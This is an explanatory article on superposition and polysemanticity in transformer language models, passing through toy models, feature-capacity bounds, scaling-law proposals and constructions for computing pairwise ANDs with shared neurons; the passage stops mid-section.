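# Superposition in transformers: how feed-forward and attention layers share their units among many computations

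## Transformer layers, features and the superposition hypothesis

In artificial neural networks, superposition is the representation of more properties of the input than a layer has dimensions. The properties share dimensions, so reading one of them also picks up a little of the others. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, a single unit commonly takes part in several unrelated computations, each of which may be spread over many units. Studying what each unit responds to and contributes, then combining the results, therefore often fails to explain the network. The superposition hypothesis is that units are shared in this way because the network uses more properties than it has units.

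### The residual stream and its two kinds of layer

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. It begins by turning each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers and feed-forward layers then alternate, and each adds its output to the vector. The running total at a position is the residual stream. After $L$ pairs of layers, the stream at position $t$ is

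$$x_t^{L} = x_t^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(t) + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(t)\right],$$

where $x_t^0$ is the vector of the token itself. A last linear map turns the final stream into a score for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there for every later layer to read, unless some layer subtracts it again. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, most of which one can fold into the neighbouring weights.)

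The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, treats each position separately. It consists of $d_{\mathrm{ff}}$ neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and its output is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\mathrm{ff}}} \phi(u_i \cdot x + b_i)\, v_i + c.$$

Neuron $i$ has an input vector $u_i$, and the dot product $u_i \cdot x$ measures how well the stream matches it. To compute its activation, the neuron adds a constant $b_i$ to this dot product and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies its output vector $v_i$ by the activation and adds the result to the stream. The constant vector $c$ belongs to the layer as a whole. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) interprets $u_i$ as the key of a memory cell, which matches a pattern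 in the text, and $v_i$ as its value, which favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the layer as the same sum over neurons. Many recent models use a gated variant, in which the activation is a product of two dot products, one of them passed through the nonlinearity, but the layer can still be written as a sum over neurons.

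Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads, which work in parallel, and their outputs add up:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(t) = \sum_{h}\sum_{s \le t} A^h_{ts}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad A^h_{ts} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{x_t^\top W^h_{QK}\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right).$$

For head $h$, the matrix $W^h_{QK}$, the product of the query and key weights, assigns a score to each pair of a current position $t$ and an earlier (or identical) position $s$. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights $A^h_{ts}$ that sum to one. This part of the head, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The other part, the OV circuit, is the product $W^h_{OV}$ of the output and value weights, and it determines what information moves from position $s$ to position $t$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues stress that the two are separable. In a one-layer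 model, for instance, the QK circuit can make a head attend from the present token B back to an earlier token A, and the OV circuit can then raise the probability of some next token C.

A neuron reduces the stream at one position to a single number and writes along one fixed direction, whereas a head carries a vector from one position to another. That vector is confined to a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions ($d_{\mathrm{head}}$ in the formula). Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is also a linear function of the stream, without a nonlinearity like the neuron's $\phi$.

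Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 feed-forward layers have already written to the residual stream, each with four neurons per stream dimension. Each dimension therefore has a hundred neurons upstream and another hundred downstream. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the neurons must be communicating in superposition. The count is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how many distinct properties those neurons pass on.

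### Features, directions and neurons

For most purposes, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this token is part of a web address". Researchers have found it hard to define the word more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat" and so seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes whatever a network detects that nobody has a name for. The third, which they tentatively prefer, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular. It also assumes some of the theory, since it defines the features of a small network by what a bigger one would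 do.

How does a vector of activations represent a feature? The usual assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, the space of all values the vector could take. If the vector $h$ has $m$ dimensions and there are $n$ features, then

$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, w_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the present input and $w_i$ is its direction. The value $f_i$ may depend on the text in a very complicated, nonlinear way; only the step from feature values to activations is linear. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction.

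One reason to expect features to be represented linearly is that a neuron in the next layer can then pick one out with a single dot product, whereas a nonlinear code would take several layers to read. But the assumption of linearity probably does not hold everywhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a weak version, on which some concepts have directions, from a strong one, on which all do, and treats linearity as a useful approximation in some settings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work that found days of the week and months laid out on circles in two-dimensional subspaces. It adds that the circles may come from ordinary one-dimensional features that are correlated and compressed, so this counterexample is in dispute.

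Feature directions need not line up with neurons. The residual stream has no special coordinates for them to align with, because one could rotate the stream and counter-rotate every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Inside a feed-forward layer, however, a rotation would change the result, because $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues therefore call the basis formed by the neurons privileged. This encourages features to align with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it.

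A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) discusses the standard example, neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether all three share some subtle visual property, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron strongly, but the images showed recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models too, and attention heads may show something similar.

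### What the hypothesis claims

The superposition hypothesis is that a network's activations linearly represent more features than they have dimensions ($n > m$ in the notation above), and that this is why so many neurons are polysemantic. At most $m$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in an $m$-dimensional space, so some features must overlap. When one feature is active, reading along the direction of an overlapping feature gives a small false signal, called interference. Superposition can still benefit the network if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features will then rarely be active together.

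Overlap alone is not enough, however. If the network could not recover the features' values afterwards, it would hardly make sense to say that it represents them. Shi and colleagues therefore adopt a definition with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

1. each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. a single decoder recovers the value of every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance, measured as the share of its variance left unexplained.

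The second condition makes any claim of superposition depend on the choice of decoder and on how often the features occur. The first condition is looser than the usual description of superposition as "more features than dimensions". Two features at 80 degrees to each other in a plane could satisfy both conditions, even though the plane has room for two perpendicular directions. Shi and colleagues therefore separately count the recoverable features per dimension, and the hypothesis concerns only cases where that count is above one.

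In a stronger form of the hypothesis, Elhage and colleagues propose that networks used in practice are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks." The simulated network would be much larger and have one neuron for every feature. Most of its neurons would be silent on any given input, and its features would not interfere with one another. The weaker form concerns only what a vector of activations holds, while under the stronger form the small network's weights also approximate the larger network's operations, and each real neuron takes part in many of them. In 2022 the evidence for this claim about computation was a toy network that computed absolute values for more inputs than it had neurons.

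The difference affects how a model can be explained. If only storage is in superposition, one could hope to find the feature directions and still describe the computation in terms of the actual neurons. If the stronger form is right, the actual neurons are the wrong units for an explanation, and a good explanation would describe the larger network, which nobody has built and whose size is unknown.

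### Polysemanticity is not superposition

It is tempting to treat a polysemantic neuron as proof of superposition. But the first is an observation and the second a possible cause, and a small example is enough to separate them. Take two features and two neurons, with directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$. Each neuron carries one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(-1, 1), \qquad h = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(f_1 - f_2,\; f_1 + f_2).$$

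Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the dot product $w_1 \cdot h$ returns $f_1$ exactly, with no interference from $f_2$. The features are not in superposition because there are only two of them in two dimensions. Similarly, almost any rotation of $m$ perpendicular features in $m$ dimensions makes every neuron respond to every feature without superposition.

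The implication does hold in the other direction. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least two features must share a neuron, because every represented feature has a nonzero component on at least one neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) identifies this as the pigeonhole principle. Not every neuron has to be shared, and the toy networks of 2022 contained monosemantic neurons alongside polysemantic ones.

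Rotation is only one way to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* collects several more. Two features that usually occur together may end up on one neuron because there is little to gain from telling them apart. Training may also stop at a solution that is good but messy. And sometimes the computation itself calls for mixing. The essay's example is a network of four neurons trained to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$. A natural way to do this with ReLUs is to approximate $(x+y)^2$ and $(x-y)^2$ and take the difference, since

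$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right].$$

A researcher who tested those neurons by varying $x$ and $y$ one at a time would find that they respond to both and might call them polysemantic, even though there are four neurons for only two dimensions. Perhaps the real features are $x+y$ and $x-y$. The essay allows for that reading, which suggests that whether a neuron seems polysemantic can depend on which features one looks for.

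The essay's author still expects superposition to account for a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real models. Correlation is indeed a poor explanation for the clearest cases, in which a neuron responds to unrelated inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, however, no one has measured how much superposition, rotation and accidents of training each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model.

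### From word vectors to toy models

The idea of superposition predates its use in interpretability. Closely related ideas appear in neuroscience, in theories of how populations of neurons encode stimuli, and in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. In an early version for language, Arora and colleagues (2018) proved, under a simplified statistical model of how text arises, that the vector of a word with several senses is approximately a sum of one vector per sense, weighted by how frequent each sense is. They also recovered the sense vectors by sparse coding, which expresses data as sums of a few elements from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) traces the modern notion of superposition to this work and to an essay by Gabriel Goh, also on embeddings.

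In one of the later layers of InceptionV1, a vision model, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it frees neurons for other tasks. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can still determine which of the two was present. This case is more informative than neuron 4e:55 because the network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so difficulty in telling them apart cannot explain the mixing.

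None of these observations came from a network whose features were known in advance. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on synthetic data with known features and showed that superposition occurs in them when the features are sparse. They were cautious about extending this result to real models. Their main argument for its relevance was that the toy networks reproduce patterns seen in practice. For example, the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 grows with depth, and features are presumably sparser in deeper layers.

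Barez and colleagues' survey explicitly describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The most impressive evidence for it comes from methods that assume it. Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary of some 34 million directions on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and many of the directions they examined had clear meanings. About 65% of the 34 million never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million, presumably far more than the stream has dimensions. But the researchers chose the size of the dictionary, so the number of directions doesn't show how many features the model has. Barez and colleagues also point out that such methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition. Templeton and colleagues themselves considered the theory pragmatically useful but admitted that it "still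 isn't that tested". Testing it directly would require knowing a large model's true features, to see whether they outnumber its dimensions, and researchers are still using these methods to look for those features.

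## How an activation vector holds more features than it has dimensions

Much of the theory of superposition concerns the toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained on synthetic features, or a close variant of it.

### The toy model

Each input is a list of $n$ feature values, $f = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$. Every feature is independently zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The list stands for the activations of the larger, imagined network that has one neuron per feature. The network under study compresses it into a vector $h$ of only $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

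$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b).$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$, and the network reads every feature along its own direction. For a single feature this gives

$$\hat f_i = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\|w_i\|^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big).$$

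Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the average of

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error in feature $i$ costs.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With a purely linear readout, the interference from adding another feature always cancels or outweighs the benefit. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. In one experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, each feature was 70% as important as the one before it. When all features were always active, the network again kept the top five. As the features became sparser, it also represented others in overlapping directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only at higher sparsity.

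The ReLU helps by removing negative interference from the readings of absent features. If only feature $j$ is active and $w_i \cdot w_j$ is negative, the reading of feature $i$ is negative, and the ReLU replaces it with the correct value, zero. A slightly negative bias can also cancel small positive interference, although it shrinks the real signals too. The remaining errors arise mostly when several features are active together, which is rare if they are sparse.

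### Three features in two dimensions

A small case shows the whole trade-off. Take three equally important features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and each present with probability $p$ independently of the others. The network has two dimensions. Let the three directions be unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another, so that the dot product of any two is $\cos 120^\circ = -\tfrac12$, and set the bias to zero. Then

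$$\hat f_1 = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3\right),$$

and similarly for the other two features.

| Features present | Probability | Reading of each present feature | Reading of each absent feature | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(1-p)^3$ | – | 0 | 0 |
| One | $3p(1-p)^2$ | 1 | 0 (from $-\tfrac12$) | 0 |
| Two | $3p^2(1-p)$ | 0.5 | 0 (from $-1$) | 0.5 |
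| Three | $p^3$ | 0 | – | 3 |

One feature alone comes back exactly. Two features weaken each other to half strength, and three cancel completely. The expected squared error is

$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12 + p^3\cdot 3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3.$$

Alternatively, the network could give two of the features a dimension each and always guess the mean, $p$, for the third. Its error would be the variance of the third feature, $p(1-p)$. Sharing is better when $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3 < p(1-p)$, which simplifies to $(3p-1)(p+2) < 0$, or $p < \tfrac13$. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the error is about 0.00015 with sharing and 0.0099 with a feature dropped, about 65 times as large. If each is present half the time, the error is 0.56 with sharing and 0.25 with a feature dropped.

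A third solution gives one feature its own dimension and points the other two in opposite directions along the remaining one. The opposed features cancel only when both are present, so the loss is $2p^2$. This is between the losses from the triangle and from dropping a feature, except at $p = \tfrac13$, where all three are equal. The best of the three solutions therefore switches abruptly at that point. A trained network can also adjust the bias and the lengths of the vectors, which may make sharing worthwhile at somewhat higher values of $p$.

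The nonlinear readout is essential here. A bound from Shi and colleagues implies that any linear readout of a two-dimensional code for these three features has an expected error of at least $p(1-p)$, the same error as dropping one feature.

Some combinations of features produce the same activation vector, so no decoder can tell them apart. When all three features are present, $h$ is the zero vector, just as when none is. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates this with colours, assigning red, green and blue to the three directions. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) then map to the same point. If every colour mixes at most two of the three components, each point corresponds to only one colour.

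### Sharp transitions and regular shapes

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and a single dimension to find out when sharing appears in training, using ten networks for each combination of sparsity and relative importance. Such a network can ignore the second feature ($W = [1, 0]$), ignore the first ($W = [0, 1]$), or store both in opposite directions ($W = [1, -1]$). As sparsity or importance changed gradually, the trained weights jumped from one of these solutions to another, which they call a phase change. Their loss calculations explain the jump in the same way as the switch at $p = \tfrac13$. Each solution's loss varies smoothly, but the best solution changes where the loss curves cross.

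Shi and colleagues mention an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, for the version without a bias, that found a regime these three solutions do not cover. When both features are important and often active, their weights can have the same sign, so the single dimension stores roughly their sum.

With many features, the directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

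$$D_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{(w_i \cdot w_1)^2 + (w_i \cdot w_2)^2 + \dots + (w_i \cdot w_n)^2}.$$

A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and a feature the network does not represent scores 0. Each feature in the triangle above scores $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$. The measured values clustered at a few fractions: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms. These small groups of features occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its group. Several of the shapes are also solutions of the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons that repel one another would settle on a sphere.

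Some of this geometry may not carry over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues found it almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected that part of it was peculiar to their model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) supports that suspicion with a toy model that has a quadratic nonlinearity. It uses the same measure under the name "capacity". The capacities of all features add up to at most $m$, and training in effect divides this total among them. As in the ReLU model, a feature is ignored, shares dimensions or has one to itself. But where the ReLU model forms many small shapes, the quadratic model can put its shared features into one large block. Its condition for sharing also differs, requiring a feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much of its variation comes from rare, large values, to be above 3. For yes/no features that are usually absent, this means $p$ below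 about 0.21. Sharing among sparse features therefore looks fairly general, but the exact threshold and the polygons depend on the model.

Real features are also correlated, which affects which of them share dimensions. In the toy model, features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room. With less room, their directions end up close together, and with even less, the network stores only a combination of the features. Features that rarely occur together tend to point in opposite directions, where their interference does little harm.

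Interference makes a model more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which the average loss does not reflect. The reading of one feature responds slightly to many others, so an adversary can disturb it considerably by changing each of those others a little. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are other good explanations.

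### How many features fit

A large activation space has room for far more almost-perpendicular directions than polygons in a plane suggest. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions is a sum of $m$ small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is $1/\sqrt m$, or about 0.7 in two dimensions and 0.01 in ten thousand. The chance that it exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. This bound shrinks so quickly as $m$ grows that one can choose about $e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$ vectors without the dot product of any pair exceeding $\varepsilon$ in size. For $m = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 70 billion directions, with every pair within six degrees of perpendicular.

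A cleverer arrangement cannot do much better on average. For $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the mean squared overlap between pairs is at least

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)},$$

which is close to $1/m$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. Random directions already achieve about $1/m$. The triangle meets the bound exactly, with a squared overlap of 1/4 for every pair.

So the number of directions hardly constrains a large model. The tighter limit is on how many features can be active at once, because their interference adds up. With $k$ active features, the total interference on a reading is typically around $\sqrt{k/m}$, since the contributions partly cancel. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to about $k/\sqrt m$.

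*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* turns this reasoning into theorems about the toy model. Features are either present or absent, and recovery only requires the output to be nonzero for exactly those present. If the directions are spread evenly enough and features occur at random, recovery almost always succeeds with up to the order of $m/\log n$ active features. If recovery has to work for every possible combination, the limit is only of the order of $\sqrt m$. In an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, all pairs of directions overlap by the same amount, 1/7. The worst-case theorem guarantees recovery for any three active features, but the same directions also allow recovery of a combination of six shown in the paper.

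The width a vector needs also depends on how its features are read out. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 theorem by Garg and colleagues on recovering feature values with one fixed linear map. For the map to be accurate for every combination of $k$ active features, the width $m$ has to grow almost as $k^2$, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of $h$ can work with a width of about $k \log(n/k)$. A researcher could run such a search on a model's activations, but the next layer of a transformer has only dot products and a simple nonlinearity, so a vector may contain information that the network can't readily use.

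These theorems are all about storing features along well-chosen directions. They don't show that training finds such directions, and computing new features from stored ones takes more dimensions than storage alone.

### A proposed link to scaling laws

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size, a relationship called a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) proposes that interference is an important part of the reason. Liu, Liu and Gore made some features in the toy model more frequent than others, and controlled the degree of superposition through weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks the weights. Ordinary weight decay gave weak superposition, in which the network represents only the most frequent features. Reversing its sign, so that weights grew towards unit length, gave strong superposition, in which the network represents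 nearly all features and they overlap.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network leaves out. This loss follows a power law in the width $m$ only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law. If the frequency of the $i$-th feature is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, the loss falls with an exponent of about $\alpha - 1$. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from the squared overlaps between features, which are around $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the loss. This scaling held for a wide range of frequency distributions and failed only when frequencies fell off very steeply.

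Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and the corresponding row of the model's output matrix as its direction. Squared overlaps between directions fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, compared with the theory's predicted exponent of 1. They also inferred an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$ from published results on the Chinchilla models.

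The agreement is encouraging but doesn't establish the mechanism. The vectors for fifty thousand tokens have to overlap in a few thousand dimensions, and random vectors would also have squared overlaps of $1/m$, so the measured overlap is little evidence of what causes the loss. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/width. In one, many parameters do the same job and their independent errors average out, although Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to models with more parameters than necessary. The larger models in each family are also usually deeper as well as wider, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. A more direct test would change the interference in a language model while keeping its width constant and see whether the loss changes as predicted.

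Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed up in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* by varying depth and width at a fixed number of parameters. They trained small transformers in 152 shapes, with budgets between 0.3 and 50 million parameters. For each, they computed a number combining how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input with how much the responses to different input coordinates overlap. Within every budget from 10 million parameters up, shapes with a lower loss also tended to have a lower value, with correlations of at least 0.95. There was no such relation at 1 million and 1.6 million parameters (correlations of −0.19 and −0.06). This measure differs considerably from superposition as Elhage and colleagues define it, because a model can have a low value just by responding weakly to its input. In one of Sun and colleagues' toy experiments, a constant guess, which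 does not respond to the input at all, had a slightly lower loss than the trained network. In the transformers, the best depth grew faster than the best width as the budget increased, so width is evidently not the only bottleneck.

### Shared neurons without a shortage of room

In the accounts so far, neurons are shared because there are too few of them. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity and think both causes could operate in one network.

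*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, describes the mechanism. Its network resembles the toy model above but has at least as many neurons as features ($m \ge n$). Each input has only one active feature, and the loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations. Initially, each feature has small random weights to all neurons. Training to reconstruct the feature increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until only one neuron represents the feature.

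The random starting weights determine which of the $m$ neurons each feature ends up on, so two features have a $1/m$ chance of landing on the same one. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, and both features can stay. With $n$ features there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is around $n^2/4m$. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed with the formula.

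Such a pair meets both conditions of Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition, since its directions overlap and a ReLU can recover both features. But the layer as a whole has no more features than dimensions, and some of its neurons are idle.

The experiment favours this outcome because no two features were ever active together, so sharing a neuron had no drawback. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes co-occurred. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features co-occur very rarely in practice, but agreed that this needed testing. Language models are also rarely trained with the penalty on activations, although Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. The same kind of penalty made neurons more monosemantic in another toy model, described in *Engineering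 Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), so its effect depends on the setting.

Widening the layer would separate the two accounts if the set of features stayed the same. Polysemanticity caused by a shortage of neurons should disappear once there are as many neurons as features, whereas incidental polysemanticity declines only as $1/m$ and persists until there are roughly $n^2$ neurons. This test works in a toy model, but a wider language model may learn more features. Another test is to train the same network from several random starting points. Accidental pairings should differ from run to run, while a shortage might produce the same groups each time, because features that rarely occur together interfere little when they share a neuron. Differing pairings would be harder to interpret, since a shortage would also produce them if the features were more or less interchangeable.

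The most informative test would be to remove the sharing while keeping the width and the features the same. If the loss did not rise, the network did not need the sharing. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* contains a result of this kind. Starting training with negative average biases made neurons about as monosemantic as the best penalty did, at a lower loss, so sharing depends on the path training takes as well as on the available capacity. Lecomte and colleagues call for measurements of this trade-off between performance and polysemanticity in networks trained on real tasks.

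Such measurements also require a reliable count of polysemantic neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron which responds to both "river bank" and "savings bank" may only be detecting the word "bank", which is a single feature. They compared the activations of feed-forward neurons on 407 ambiguous words in nine models of up to 70 billion parameters. The same word in two senses produced more similar activations than two different words with the same meaning. In GPT-2, a conservative correction for this effect reclassified 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons that a standard score had marked as polysemantic.

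## How a feed-forward layer computes with shared neurons

When features share neurons, computing a new feature, such as one that is present exactly when two others are, is harder than preserving the value of an existing one. Stored features add up, so an active feature shifts a linear reading of an overlapping one by the same amount whatever else is active. But a neuron applies its nonlinearity to its total input, so the effect of one feature depends on all the others that share the neuron.

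Suppose two features feed a ReLU neuron with weight 1 each. If the first has value 1 and the second is inactive, the neuron's activation is 1. If the second has value −1 instead, the inputs sum to zero and the neuron outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to anything computed from the first feature. Two features can also together activate a neuron that neither would activate alone.

### Absolute values from too few neurons

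Elhage and colleagues tested whether training can cope with this. Their network receives $n$ sparse features, which can now be negative as well as positive, and has to output the absolute value of each:

$$h = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_1 f), \qquad y = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_2 h + b), \qquad \text{target } y_i = |f_i|.$$

Since $|f_i| = \operatorname{ReLU}(f_i) + \operatorname{ReLU}(-f_i)$, two neurons can compute a feature's absolute value exactly, one for each sign. A network trained with three features and six neurons learned this solution. With 100 features and 40 neurons, there were only enough neurons to do this for 20 features. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, the network shared neurons among features and approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

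At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic, while some others were highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its primary feature, so a researcher who looked only at them would probably think the neuron was monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues point out that language-model neurons often look interpretable at their strongest activations and much less so at weaker ones.

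They also traced how one of the trained networks limits the damage from sharing. Consider a neuron with activation

$$\operatorname{ReLU}\left(2f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2\right)$$

and output weights of $\tfrac12$ to the first output and 2 to the second. It handles positive values of $f_1$ and negative values of $f_2$. If only $f_2$ is active, at −1, the activation is ½. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives an unwanted ¼. If only $f_1$ is active, at 1, the activation is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives an unwanted 4. Another neuron therefore inhibits the second output whenever this would happen, making its total negative, and the output ReLU replaces the negative number with zero.

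With equal weights, each feature would add 1 to the other's output. The asymmetric weights push most of the interference in one direction, where one more neuron can cancel it. When both features are active, that neuron may also suppress a correct second output, but this is rare if the features are sparse.

The experiment doesn't measure how much extra computation the network gains by sharing neurons. Making the features sparser also changes the task, so the losses at different sparsities aren't comparable.

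### Computing every AND of two features

For a general account, researchers have turned to networks whose weights they choose by hand. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, consider features that are either present (1) or absent (0), and ask for the AND of every pair. One neuron can compute one AND:

$$x_1 \wedge x_2 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

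The sum reaches 2 only if both features are present, and subtracting 1 leaves zero or less in every other case. But $n$ features form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 1,000 features would need 499,500 such neurons.

This construction uses far fewer neurons. Each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are present. A single active neuron doesn't show which features those are. To find out whether features A and B are both present, one averages the activations of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

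Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, each neuron reads any given feature independently with probability 1/10, and exactly three features are present. About 100 neurons read both feature A and feature B.

| Features present | Activation of a neuron that reads A and B | Average over such neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and one other | 1, plus 1 if it reads the other | 1.1 |
| A and two others | How many of the two others it reads | 0.2 |
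| Three others | 1 if it reads two of them, 2 if it reads all three | 0.03 |

A threshold of ½ gives the right answer for nearly all combinations. None of the averages depends on the total number of features, so the same 10,000 neurons could handle 10,000 features and their 50 million pairs. But with more pairs, at least one is more likely to get an unlucky set of neurons by chance. Preventing this for every pair takes extra width, which grows only as a power of $\log n$.

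The number of features present matters much more. If A and 19 other features are present but B is absent, the average is 1.9, well above the threshold. Connecting each neuron to fewer features would reduce this interference, but it would leave fewer neurons to average over for each pair. With a connection probability of 1/100, only about one neuron would be connected to both A and B.

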